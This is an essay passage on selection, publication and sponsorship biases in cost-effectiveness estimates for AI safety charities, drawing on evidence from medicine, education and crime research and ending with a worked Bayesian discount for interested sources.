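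People who join AI safety tend to believe both that the risk is large and that their work can reduce it. Someone who is certain of catastrophe and sees no way to prevent it has little reason to join. The threshold for joining therefore applies to the product of the two beliefs, and insiders will tend to overestimate both the risk and the usefulness of their work. In the model where the top half join, if the two beliefs vary independently and by the same amount, the sixfold overestimate splits into a factor of 2.5 for the risk and 2.5 for the usefulness of the work. Replacing the insiders' risk figure with a neutral one would still leave the usefulness of the work overestimated by a factor of 2.5. The tournament's questions covered many risks, but not how much particular projects would reduce them.

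### Perhaps insiders know more

The main reply to this is that people may join a field because they have understood something about it. Most people who think carefully about vaccines end up believing in them, and nobody corrects for this by averaging their views with those of people who haven't thought about the subject. Suppose a field is worth 57 units, but only the tenth of people who have studied it closely know this, and everyone else guesses around 1. A survey would find insiders 57 times as optimistic as the typical person. It would find the same thing if the true value were 1 and the insiders were the people who overestimated it most.

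The general public's estimates are a poor substitute for the truth, because people who haven't studied a question can give very noisy answers. A commenter on the Institute's announcement pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the Institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less.

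Another commenter listed a few forecasters with especially strong recent records who put the risk from AI above the average superforecaster's figure, but admitted that the sample was small and confounded by these people's ties to the worried community. The Institute found the opposite pattern among AI experts when it scored participants on how well they predicted each other's forecasts. The best fifth of the experts, only five people, put extinction at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Superforecasters did well on the same measure mainly by predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because many of them know each other. The scored short-range questions also don't settle whether better forecasters see more risk, because participants' accuracy on them had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risk.

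If the experts did know more, they should be able to explain it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had changed the other's views much after four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The people most worried about AI also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, which is an easy mistake for someone who mostly talks to others who are worried. Karger and colleagues think people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they won't find out for a long time whether their forecasts were accurate.

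I wouldn't expect much persuasion from the format, though, whoever was right.

Some participants later recalled large teams of mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for replies. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Two people with different views might learn more from talking for an hour than from exchanging such comments for months.

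People can also leave a field because of what they learn while working in it. Suppose everyone who joins learns something about the field's value over the next two years, and those who learn that the work achieves little leave. The people who stay will again be the optimists, even if the original joiners had an accurate view on average. Those who left have the inside knowledge described in the reply, but they seldom estimate the impact of the field they left, since they have new jobs and often still have friends in the old field.

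People who never joined are rarer still among authors. Somebody who thinks AI safety is about as useful as an ordinary charity has little reason to work in it or to attack it. The outsiders who do write are mostly those who find it absurd or harmful, so a reader may see a group of very high views and a few very low ones, with almost nothing in between. Averaging the two groups doesn't recover the missing middle, because the result depends on how many of each happened to write. (Which finished estimates then reach the public is a further filter.)

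### How to tell knowledge from selection

Researchers could ask people their views of the field before they enter it and every year afterwards, even if they leave. If future insiders were already far more optimistic than their classmates before they had read much, selection would explain most of the gap. If their optimism rose after they joined, that would point to learning, although new colleagues can also change people's views without giving them better evidence.

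An experiment could separate these better. Researchers could pay a random sample of machine learning scientists to spend a month studying the best arguments for and against a line of safety work, then compare their estimates with those of a similar group that did not. Because assignment would be random, prior belief couldn't explain a difference between the groups. If the first group moved most of the way to the insiders' view, the reply that insiders know more would look much stronger. The commenter who suspected that the tournament had attracted unusually open-minded experts suggested the cheaper test of recruiting a third group of academics who work on unrelated topics and whose time is just as valuable.

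More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' view of how fast AI advances, but it would be little evidence of whether they can judge which projects make AI safer.

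## Which estimates are made and which are published

Someone who could fairly estimate an AI safety project's impact may never do so, and an organisation may keep a finished estimate private. An estimate reaches donors only after at least five decisions in its favour, usually made by different people.

| Decision | Who makes it | What a low result could cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the estimate | a donor or funder | a past grant looks like a mistake |
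| Finish it | the evaluator | goodwill in a small field, perhaps future work |
| Share data | the organisation under review | grants, applicants and morale |
| Release it | the evaluator, or whoever paid | a strained relationship, or a weaker appeal to donors |
| Repeat it | other organisations, fundraisers and journalists | usually little, but a low number rarely helps their case |

A slight reluctance to pass on low estimates at each step is enough to distort what readers see. In the earlier example, the courses' true value is 20, and half of the honest estimates come out at 10 and half at 30. If a low estimate is 20% less likely than a high one to pass each of the five decisions, it is about a third as likely to pass them all (0.8⁵ is 0.33). Readers will then see three high estimates for every low one, with an average of 25.

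The 20% figure is invented, because nobody has counted how many AI safety estimates drop out at each step. An estimate can also drop out for reasons unrelated to anyone's interests.

### A review that nobody blocked

Mikolaj Kniejski asked donors on Manifund for between $500 and $3,000 in *Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs*, probably in late 2024. The smallest sum would have paid for a rough spreadsheet of papers, citations and grants. For $2,000, he would also have asked the organisations for data, such as how many people had taken part in their programmes. The full $3,000 was only a third of what Manifund's regrantors gave to the *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*.

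Two people whose organisations Kniejski might have reviewed offered him money. One was Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, the training programme for safety researchers. Kidd wanted more public impact analysis, but pledged only part of the sum, to leave room for other donors and to reduce his conflict of interest. He also disclosed that his future as a Manifund regrantor probably depended on how well the projects he had funded turned out, which was a less obvious conflict. He asked Kniejski to name him as a funder with a conflict, and to put the key results in a public database where others could spot discrepancies.

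The other was Austin Chen of Manifund, who offered a small donation but had doubts. He wasn't sure that Kniejski understood how big the task was, and would have been more excited if someone with a track record, such as Nuño Sempere, were helping. He also questioned whether cost-effectiveness was a good measure for a research field, and suggested working through one example in public first so that people could criticise the method. Kniejski agreed that he might not be the best person for the job. He had planned to judge research mainly by citations, and admitted that in the worst case he would only find out how well organisations communicated their findings.

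About two months later, Kniejski withdrew. He wrote that he wasn't short of money and that donors could perhaps spend it better elsewhere. He had also read about how the organisations expected their work to help, and concluded that "no one knows what to do when it comes to technical research". In one comment he said he had decided against the project, but in another he said he had decided only against taking the money. Chen let the proposal expire and returned the offers. Kniejski had asked which organisations Chen would most like to see analysed, and Chen put Manifund first.

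There is no sign that anyone suppressed this review. But Kniejski's second reason for stopping, his belief that nobody knows what to do in technical research, could still bias the public record. That is a fairly pessimistic view, and someone more impressed by the research might have continued and published some high numbers. Kniejski's view appears only in a comment on an expired funding page, where few donors will see it.

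### Twenty hours on fifty organisations

Lydia Nottingham's *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* (2025) reports what she learned from a week spent exploring whether Manifund could do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health. She put in about 20 hours of thinking and expected that she would have written something quite different after 100 hours.

There were more than 50 organisations, too many to assess at once, so she narrowed the field to nonprofits that try to make very advanced AI systems themselves safe, rather than test them or campaign for rules. This left 13, six of which were publicly asking for donations. She was too unsure to rank the six and published no cost-effectiveness figures.

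Five of the six had sought funds on Manifund, and she had found some of them only because of that, so she could easily have missed a good organisation that was raising money privately. She would also have liked to learn from the reasoning of larger funders, but Longview's public material featured just three AI grants. Her week's work led to a tool that scores grant proposals with language models, which she built soon afterwards with Chen and a colleague, but it did not lead to the public evaluation she had set out to write.

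### The reasons people gave for the gap

When Trazzi asked in September 2025 whether any public cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities existed, several people explained why there were so few, mostly citing how hard the work would be. Chen compared AI safety to early-stage investing, where people bet on unproven teams without the plentiful data that analysts of listed companies have. Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, pointed out that estimates go out of date quickly. For example, a group that works mainly with one political party might lose most of its expected value after an election. A comparison with GiveWell's charities would also require a position on contested ethical questions, such as how much future people count.

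Other answers were about who would want the result. Zabel thought that AI safety probably had far fewer small and medium-sized donors who would respond to an estimate. Donors in general may also have little interest in such information. *Evaluation-aversion and obstacles to considering charity impact* describes a laboratory game in which about 40% of subjects declined free information about how much the other player would receive, which gave them an excuse to be less generous. It also lists evidence that people seldom look for information about a charity's effectiveness and are reluctant to pay for it. Michael Dickens said in the thread that he was open to commissions for this sort of work, and nobody publicly accepted the offer there.

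Chen had a simpler explanation for the big funders' silence. Coefficient and Longview could show their analyses to their own donors and would get the donors' money either way, so publishing would gain them little and would expose them to criticism. An adviser at Longview confirmed in the same thread that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates, and offered its advice to people who want to give more than $100,000 a year. Someone with $1,000 to give gets no such help, although the estimates may already exist. GiveWell also does most of its cost-effectiveness analysis in-house, according to the Center for Global Development, but it publishes its models.

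Chen, Zabel and the Longview adviser all worked for funders, and a funder that would rather not publish estimates benefits if everyone agrees that publishing isn't worth the trouble. But Dickens, who stood to earn money from such estimates, also thought that nobody could make them rigorous. It seems fair to accept that the work is hard, but to be more cautious about the claim that few people would use the estimates, since nobody has regularly given them to AI safety donors to find out.

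Fear of offending people prevents some criticism, but not all of it. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* publicly calls some of Manifund's choices of regrantor "very questionable" and gives examples. But that is an opinion about funders, which required no cooperation from them. Criticism of the largest funder is harder to arrange. A widely discussed 2021 forum post urged the effective altruism community to pay for outside evaluations of about a dozen of its main organisations, but left out Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). The author thought almost everyone's funding was too closely tied to Open Philanthropy for an independent critique to be realistic.

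In April 2026 someone returned to Trazzi's thread to ask whether Manifund had published anything. Chen pointed to the ranking of video channels and said that nothing else was planned, though he would love to see more work of this kind.

### Whether private analyses ever come out badly

The same 2021 post claimed that organisations' internal analyses rarely if ever turn out negative. Almost nobody, its author wrote, evaluates their own organisation and then announces that the work wasn't worth the money or the staff time. The author worked for one of these organisations but admitted to not having read the analyses in careful detail, and noted that the pattern would also fit a world in which they really were doing unusually good work. (Survival could explain some of it too, since an organisation that reached such a verdict might simply close.)

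An analyst at Open Philanthropy replied that this hadn't been his experience. Every time he investigated an AI-related project for funding, he concluded that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good. He therefore funded almost entirely indirect work, such as training people and building knowledge. Another grantmaker, at the Long-Term Future Fund, has written that it is probably impossible to be much more than 60 or 70% confident that any action will benefit the long-term future.

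These replies show that funders' private views can be much more pessimistic than their public image suggests. They are weaker evidence against the original claim, which was about organisations judging their own work. The analyst was looking at projects he hadn't yet funded, so a negative conclusion did him no harm and saved his employer money. Neither grantmaker named a project or gave a figure for one. An outsider who saw a long list of grants for training programmes would probably think the funder was enthusiastic about training, and wouldn't guess that more direct work had looked too risky.

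A closer counterexample is the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. According to a commenter on the post, in 2012 it focused on teaching people to think in probabilities, found that this achieved little, and dropped large parts of the curriculum after much trial and error. The commenter said participants would become more rational about flossing but seldom noticed that arguing with strangers online accomplished little. The Center also ran a randomised trial with disappointing results, but the commenter doubted that the trial was the main reason for the change.

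Here an organisation judged its own work harshly and acted on that judgment. But the commenter also said that the lesson had spread without anyone calling much attention to it, and that people who came across the Center after about 2014 mostly underestimated how wrong its first approach had been. Another reader asked whether any evidence showed that the new curriculum worked better.

The Center for AI Safety's low score for its own summer course is another exception, and in this case the organisation published the number, so "rarely if ever" is too strong. It is more defensible to say that organisations sometimes judge their own work harshly, but tend to respond by changing what they do and publish a number much less often. This is sensible for the people running the organisation, but it leaves donors with a public record that shows hardly any failures.

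After estimates are published, people choose which ones to repeat. Mox repeated a favourable estimate of viewer-minutes per dollar when it advertised its fellowship, and it had no reason to look for an unfavourable one. People without a stake may also prefer good news. In 2021 a group that promotes alternatives to meat funded an analysis of whether factories could mass-produce meat grown from cells. Its hopeful result got about 40,000 upvotes on Reddit, although a more sceptical analysis funded by Open Philanthropy was already available. Most of the people who upvoted it had probably never heard of either funder, but a story about cheap meat without slaughter is more fun to share than one about why cell-grown meat will stay expensive.

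### The price of showing the numbers

The 2021 post used ALLFED, which works on food for disasters, as an example of possible motivated reasoning, because Sempere's review was less favourable than ALLFED's own model. Sempere commented that ALLFED was being criticised especially heavily because it had published a quantitative estimate. He thought it was not uniquely terrible "but rather uniquely transparent". The author agreed and added Sempere's remark to the post.

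Suppose two organisations each do 20 units of good per dollar, but donors believe that each does 40. One publishes its model, a critic finds that the inputs were too generous, and donors cut their estimate to 20. The other publishes nothing, so donors still believe 40 and move their money there. The first organisation has lost half its apparent value because it helped donors reach the correct figure. Its director will probably hesitate to publish next year, and other directors who saw this happen may hesitate too.

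Donors could avoid this by applying what they learn from one organisation's model to similar organisations. If two organisations have similar staff, incentives and methods, finding that one exaggerated its impact twofold is evidence that the other exaggerated too. A donor who halves both estimates has no reason to move money away from the organisation that published its model.

Critics have trouble when little of the reasoning is public. A year after the post, its author wrote that one of its main weaknesses was criticising only the few visible targets. The author explained that the most important decisions came from a small group whose reasoning was private, and that inaction was harder to criticise than action. The author thought more of the reasoning was becoming public by that time.

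### What readers should make of silence

If organisations hide low estimates, perhaps donors should treat a missing estimate as a low one. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under ideal conditions, this would force nearly everyone to publish.

Suppose every organisation has a true score between 0 and 100, evenly spread, and can either prove its score or keep quiet. If all keep quiet, donors will guess 50 for each. Every organisation above 50 then does better by publishing. Donors realise that the silent ones all score below 50 and guess 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. The guess falls to 12.5, and so on, until donors assume that any silent organisation has a score of 0, and only an organisation that does score 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

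Real people don't follow this reasoning very far. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published an experiment in 2021 in which one player knew a number and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more if the second guessed high, while the second earned more for guessing accurately. The first players revealed high numbers and withheld lower ones. Many of the second players guessed too high when the number was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found a similar pattern among moviegoers. Films that studios don't show to critics before release tend to be below average, but audiences don't seem to infer this.

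AI safety donors seldom learn what unpublished estimates contained, so they get almost no feedback of this kind. They are likely to be too trusting, like the less experienced players in the experiment.

But it would also be a mistake to treat every silent organisation in AI safety as a failure, because most of them have probably never made an estimate. The accountant Ronald Dye extended the theory to this case in 1985. If a share *p* of organisations have an estimate, and the rest couldn't publish one if they wanted to, then with evenly spread scores the right guess about a silent organisation is

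guess = 100 × √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p))

| Organisations that have an estimate | Right guess about a silent one | Silent ones that are withholding an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 5% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

If one organisation in ten in a field has an estimate of its impact, the lack of a published estimate should lower a donor's guess of an organisation's impact only from 50 to 49. Nobody knows what share of AI safety organisations have estimates, but Kniejski searched two discussion sites and found only four earlier efforts to estimate impact, including the Center for AI Safety's models and a self-assessment by MATS.

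The theory also assumes that organisations can prove their scores. An AI safety organisation can prove how many students it taught, but not how many of them would have entered the field anyway, so even an organisation with an excellent result may doubt that donors would believe it. An organisation that doesn't publish its figures may still share them with its main funders. If a grantee can send its figures privately to Coefficient, publishing them brings in little extra money.

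Donors can infer more from an organisation's silence when they know that a number exists. If an organisation published its cost per trained researcher every year and then stopped without explanation, a donor would be right to ask why.

### The dispute over giving up explicit estimates

In July 2023 the philosopher David Thorstad, who writes a blog critical of effective altruism, wrote that some effective altruists had once dismissed political action because it had no detailed cost-effectiveness analysis. Some of the same people were now promoting work on the long-term future with only a sketchy analysis or none. He asked whether they had discovered new arguments or changed their minds about old ones. If they couldn't explain the change, critics would have some grounds to suspect that the cause was "sociological rather than philosophical".

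In *The value of cost effectiveness analysis*, the forum user smountjoy admitted to being one of the people who had switched. The user's best explanation was an honest reassessment of the arguments, but the user agreed that the situation "smells like motivated reasoning".

There was also a more innocent explanation. As smountjoy remembered it, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, first focused narrowly on measurable charities because that was tractable at the time, then broadened his focus as he learned more. In this account, he had insisted on cost-effectiveness analysis for practical reasons, never as a matter of principle. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* cited a 2011 GiveWell post in which Karnofsky argued that even unbiased estimates of expected value shouldn't be taken literally, so he can't have invented his doubts later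 to protect AI safety. But that argument resembles Smith and Winkler's adjustment, which lowers speculative estimates the most. It is a reason to distrust a large claim with little evidence, and leaving out the number doesn't make the claim any better supported.

A participant in the 2021 discussion defended the retreat with an example from his own career. When he was deciding where to work, he considered his freedom to choose research topics, his ability to speak publicly, his salary, and how easily he could change jobs if the situation in AI changed. To put all this into one model, he would have had to convert research, donations and public communication into the same unit, and predict what he would work on at each employer. He thought most of the inputs would still have been intuitive guesses. He said a typical model of a question about the long-term future took about a year to build,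 and nobody can run a trial to find out whether an arms race leads to extinction.

The 2021 post disputes this with an analogy to medicine. Doctors can't test their ideas as cleanly as physicists can, but that doesn't make a doctor's intuition a better guide to a drug than a clinical trial. The post argues that even if models work badly for AI safety, verbal judgment may work worse, and readers will find its errors harder to spot.

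A commenter on smountjoy's post offered another defence, that crude reasoning does little damage when the projects are unlikely to do harm. Someone pointed out in reply that AI safety projects can backfire, for instance by speeding up the development of more capable AI. If the Open Philanthropy analyst was right that harm is often nearly as likely as benefit, this defence fails for the projects he looked at.

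Both sides tended to assume that explicit estimates had mostly disappeared. Three grantmakers consulted for the 2021 post seemed to confirm this, but the Open Philanthropy analyst replied that his organisation still made lots of them internally, and Longview uses them as well. Part of the apparent decline may therefore be that organisations stopped publishing estimates but kept making them. This weakens the argument that such estimates are useless, since busy people evidently find them worth the time. They could still be more useful to the people who made them, who know which inputs were wild guesses, than to a stranger who sees only the result.

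Thorstad's suspicion could be tested against funders' records. If a funder rejected political or animal welfare projects for lack of a cost-effectiveness estimate but funded similarly uncertain AI safety projects without one, a general argument against estimates couldn't explain the difference. The funder might still have another good reason. The funder would have to agree to the test, because the rejected applications and the notes on them are private.

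## How large the bias is where it has been measured, and how far to discount for it

Few estimates by interested parties in AI safety can be compared with an outsider's. Ajeya Cotra concluded that 80,000 Hours had overstated part of its impact by a factor of two, and Trazzi and his evaluators differed by a factor of ten over the quality of his clips. These cases are public because somebody checked or complained, so they may not be typical. Researchers in medicine, education and crime prevention have compared interested and independent results across hundreds or thousands of studies, which gives a better idea of the usual gap.

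### Drug companies and the price of a healthy year

Health economists often report what a treatment costs per quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted for how healthy it is. Drug companies want this figure to look low because many insurers and public health systems use it to decide what to pay for. *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (Bell, Urbach and colleagues, 2006) collected 494 studies that had appeared by 2001. The median cost per quality-adjusted year was $13,083 in studies with industry money and $27,400 in studies with other funding, so the sponsors' treatments looked about twice as cost-effective. The third of studies that didn't name a funder had a median of $18,900, between the other two, as one would expect if some of them had undisclosed industry money.

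The raw gap could arise because companies study different treatments, or study them in different countries. But after Bell and colleagues adjusted for differences such as location and methodological quality, industry-funded studies still had 3.2 times the odds of reporting a result below $50,000.

Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, repeated the comparison on 8,192 analyses from 1976 to 2021, 30% of them industry-funded. They used the same registry as Bell and colleagues, so the samples overlap. They adjusted for disease, region, year, time horizon, type of treatment, study design, quality score and whether the analysis counted costs to society as a whole. Among the 5,877 analyses in which the treatment worked better than the alternative but cost more, the reported cost per unit of health gained was 33% lower when industry funded the analysis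 (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%), which makes a treatment look 1.5 times as cost-effective.

Nearly all of this gap came from studies that build a model, combining inputs from many sources and projecting the results years ahead. Among these, industry-funded studies reported costs 35% lower than the others did. Among studies that calculate cost-effectiveness from patient data collected during a clinical trial, the industry-funded ones reported costs 12% higher, though with only 596 such studies the true figure could be anywhere from 20% lower to 58% higher. The pattern fits the consultant's account of shading one choice after another in a device's favour, since a model involves more choices. Xie and Zhou also cite earlier research in which sponsored studies tended to choose inputs that favoured their products. The gap was 38% among the analyses with the best quality scores, and there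 was no clear gap among those with the worst.

Companies may also have better products than their critics think, or pay only for analyses they expect to go well. The best check is to have two parties analyse the same treatment. Bell and colleagues cite such a comparison from NICE, the British agency that advises on which treatments the health service should pay for. Manufacturers estimated significantly lower costs per healthy year than academic assessors did for the same technologies.

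*When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention*, a review of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins, reports that every company-sponsored study found the sponsor's statin to be good value compared with the alternatives, including competing statins. If two companies each find their own drug better value than the other's for the same patients, at least one of them is wrong.

None of these comparisons measures how far the estimates are from the truth. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, a critical comment on Xie and Zhou's work, cautions that their result does not show that models built without industry money are unbiased. If those models overstate value by a fifth, the industry-funded ones overstate it by about 80%. Unpublished results could widen the gap. About 70% of published results were below $50,000 and only about 20% were above $100,000. Xie and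 Zhou take this as a sign that unfavourable analyses often go unpublished, increasingly so among sponsored ones.

The pattern extends across clinical research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 60% of the other studies had favourable results, about 76% of the sponsored ones would. These ratios can't be converted into an estimate of how much sponsored studies overstated the benefit, because the papers that reported effect sizes were too inconsistent to pool.

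The reviewers also found that sponsored studies were no worse on randomisation, follow-up or selective reporting, and were better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). A reader with a checklist of good practice would therefore have missed the bias, just as the consultant's peer reviewers did. But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often, so it helps to read the results before the conclusion.

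A newer paper, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary trials, because people cite successful trials more.

### When the designer of a programme also tests it

In education, the interested party is often the developer who designed a programme and sells it to schools. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations that developers carried out or commissioned with evaluations by independent teams, using data from the What Works Clearinghouse, an American government collection of education studies. The benefits were about 70% larger in the developers' studies, according to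 The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, which covered a 2019 draft. If independent teams found that a reading programme raised scores by 0.10 standard deviations, developers would typically report 0.17.

According to the summary in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), Wolf and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that developers just pay for evaluations of better programmes. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that there was probably some fraud, but not in every case. She thinks developers are proud of their products and want a study that shows those products at their best. Developers also have a commercial reason, because low-achieving American schools can get certain federal money only if they choose programmes that have shown positive effects in rigorous tests.

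Wilson, Marryat and Thompson found a similar gap in research on psychological and social programmes for children. They counted only known financial conflicts of interest, and found much smaller effects in independent studies than in studies involving a programme's developer.

Crime prevention has some of the longest-running evidence. In 2005, researchers reviewed 50 earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies). Only 12 had tested whether effects were larger when the evaluator had influence over the treatment, and 11 of those found that they were. The researchers then pooled 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop individuals from reoffending. Evaluators with a great deal of influence over the treatment again reported substantially larger effects. But an evaluator can have influence without a financial stake, as when a university psychologist trains the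 staff and visits every week but may earn nothing from a good result.

### Biased results or better delivery

*No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials* (Eisner, 2009) examined two explanations for gaps like these. On the "cynical view", developers have a conflict of interest and make choices that exaggerate their results. On the "high-fidelity view", programmes work better when their developers are involved, because the developers make sure that staff deliver them properly. Eisner compared developers' trials with independent ones for four programmes, covering parenting, bullying, drug education in schools and teenagers at risk of drug use. The independent trials found much smaller effects. He concluded only that the evidence didn't rule out a substantial problem with bias.

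The high-fidelity view requires large differences in delivery. The University of Cambridge's *Poor fidelity may mean effective education strategies never see light of day* reports that researchers at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon simulated thousands of trials and found that each 5% loss of fidelity cut the effect by 5%. At that rate, delivery alone would explain a 70% gap only if independent teams delivered the programme 59% as faithfully as developers did. That could happen in a school where teachers skip half the lessons, but it seems too low for an average.

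Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, replied that there are other possible explanations. Developers may choose sites where they can already tell that the staff are competent, so their involvement may not be what makes delivery good. Independent evaluators may also want a programme to fail, because exposing a popular one brings attention. Sherman and Strang's example is an experiment on police patrols in Kansas City. In 1974 the evaluators reported that extra patrols had no effect on crime. Robberies had changed substantially, but 15 patrol areas were too few to make the change statistically significant. Almost two decades later, a larger trial in 110 high-crime locations found that extra patrols did have an effect.

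Sherman and Strang had designed restorative justice programmes, in which offenders meet their victims, so they had a stake in how readers view developers. They also had a counterexample in 12 trials of restorative justice, where the eight that independent evaluators analysed showed more benefit than the four that developers analysed.

The history of those trials makes the counterexample less clear. In London, Joanna Shapland of Sheffield University was the independent evaluator, and Sherman and Strang were the developers. The government asked the developers to comment on a draft of Shapland's final report, and Sherman told her that measuring how many people reoffended, rather than how often, was unfair to the programme. Shapland then added an analysis of how often people were reconvicted, which showed 27% fewer reconvictions across seven trials. Sherman may have been right about the measure,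 but the independent evaluator's favourable result came from an analysis the developers had suggested. Sherman and Strang disclosed this themselves and noted that almost none of this history had appeared in any report, so someone sorting papers into "developer" and "independent" would have had little chance of finding out about it.

Several comparisons could separate Eisner's two explanations.

| Comparison | If developers bias the results | If developers run programmes better |
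|---|---|---|
| An independent analyst reworks the developer's raw data | the effect shrinks | the effect stays |
| The developer runs the programme and an independent team measures it | the effect is small | the effect is large |
| An independent team runs it as faithfully as the developer and measures it | the effect is small | the effect is large |
| Both sides model the same treatment on paper | the gap remains | the gap disappears |

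The first test can miss some bias, since reworking the data won't help if the developer chose a flattering outcome to measure. The most convincing experiment would randomly assign both who runs the programme at each site and who measures the result. It would be expensive, and a developer with a good reputation has little reason to volunteer.

Something like the last comparison already exists in medicine. Better delivery can't explain the lower costs in manufacturers' submissions to NICE, because a pill is the same whoever pays for the analysis. It may still explain part of the gap in schools and prisons.

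If a safety course gets good results because its founders teach it unusually well, a donor who funds those founders is paying for that teaching and shouldn't discount the results, but a donor who pays somebody else to copy the course should.

### What carries over to AI safety

The gaps whose size can be estimated are fairly modest.

| Field | Comparison | Apparent overstatement | In powers of ten |
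|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness of treatments, to 2001 | industry money against other funding, unadjusted | 2.1 times | 0.32 |
| Cost-effectiveness of treatments, 1976–2021 | the same, adjusted | 1.5 times | 0.17 |
| Education | developers against independent teams | 1.7 times | 0.23 |

There are reasons to expect a larger gap in AI safety. School programmes are judged by test scores and crime programmes by reconvictions, and developers have to report results consistent with those measurements. AI safety estimates have no measured outcome to match. They all come from models, the type of study in which Xie and Zhou found the bias, and their inputs are less well measured than those of medical models, which can at least use recorded death rates and drug prices.

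AI safety estimators also often design the unit they use to measure their own impact. Education researchers report substantially larger effects on tests they designed themselves than on other tests, even after allowing for study design and delivery. Their own tests may cover exactly what the programme taught. Similarly, a quality-adjusted research year gives the most weight to topics that the Center for AI Safety considers relevant, which its own programmes try to promote.

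Other differences suggest a smaller gap in AI safety. A drug company can earn billions if insurers accept its product, and it knows roughly which figure it has to beat. AI safety organisations are mostly nonprofits, and their founders often gave up better-paid work. Few would get rich from a favourable estimate, though an unfavourable one can still cost them a grant.

Even if someone measured the gap between interested and independent estimates in AI safety, that gap would not include errors that both groups share. As the threshold model showed, people with no stake in a particular organisation may still have joined the field because they overrated it.

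When people estimate their own impact from many judgement calls, it seems reasonable to expect them to overstate it by a factor of about 3.2, with a range of 1.6 to 6.3 (0.5 ± 0.3 in powers of ten). The low end is close to what researchers measured in medicine and education, and the high end is below the tenfold disagreement about Trazzi's clips. This discount is a judgement, and readers who find it too harsh can use a different number in the calculation below.

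### The calculation

A donor is considering a project that claims to do ten times as much good per dollar as some benchmark, such as the grant the donor would otherwise make. In powers of ten, 0 means as good as the benchmark, 0.5 means about 3.2 times as good, and 1 means ten times. Before reading the claim, the donor thinks projects of this kind are typically about as good as the benchmark, with a spread of 0.5. The estimate also contains random error, or noise, of 0.5. The adjustment is the one Smith and Winkler proposed, with two extra terms for bias:

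updated value = prior + weight × (report − expected bias − prior)

weight = spread² ÷ (spread² + noise² + uncertainty about the bias²)

If the source is unbiased, the weight is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. The report of 1 moves the donor's estimate from 0 to 0.5, so the donor should think the project is about 3.2 times as good as the benchmark.

If the donor expects the source to overstate by 0.5, give or take 0.3, subtracting the expected bias leaves 0.5. The weight falls to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.09), or 0.42. Multiplying the two gives 0.21, which corresponds to about 1.6 times the benchmark.

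Most of that reduction is the correction for expected bias. If the donor knew that the source overstated by exactly 0.5, the result would be 1.8 times. The remaining drop, from 1.8 to 1.6, comes from uncertainty about the size of the bias. The report came in 0.5 higher than the donor expected from such a source, which could be because the project is unusually good, the random error was upward, or the source is more biased than the donor assumed. The calculation divides this 0.5 in proportion to the squared uncertainty of each explanation, attributing 0.21 to the project, 0.21 to random error and 0.08 to extra bias. The 0.08 changes the donor's estimate of the source's bias but not of the project.

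| What the donor believes about the source | Value after a report of 10 times |
|---|---|
| Unbiased | 3.2 times |
| Overstates 1.5 times, known exactly | 2.6 times |
| Overstates 3.2 times, known exactly | 1.8 times |
| Overstates by 0.5, give or take 0.3 | 1.6 times |
| Overstates by 0.5, give or take 0.6 | 1.4 times |

Uncertainty about bias matters more when a donor has many reports. Suppose 100 estimates of the same project average ten times the benchmark. If they are unbiased and independent, their random errors nearly cancel, and the donor should put the project's value at 9.8 times the benchmark. If they all share a bias of exactly 0.5 on a log10 scale, the donor can subtract it and arrive at 3.1 times. If the shared bias is 0.5 give or take 0.3, the figure falls to 2.3 times.

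The same formula applies to disappointing reports. If an organisation that tends to overstate by 0.5 orders of magnitude says its project is only as good as the benchmark, the project is probably worth about 0.6 times the benchmark. The organisation's estimate should raise this donor's opinion of the project only if it is above 3.2 times the benchmark. For a critic who gains from a low number, the expected bias is negative, so the correction raises the estimate.

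All this assumes lognormal distributions and a bias that doesn't depend on the project. In practice, the weakest projects may need the most exaggeration to survive, in which case a single discount would be too small for them and too large for the best ones.

### What the discount does to honest people

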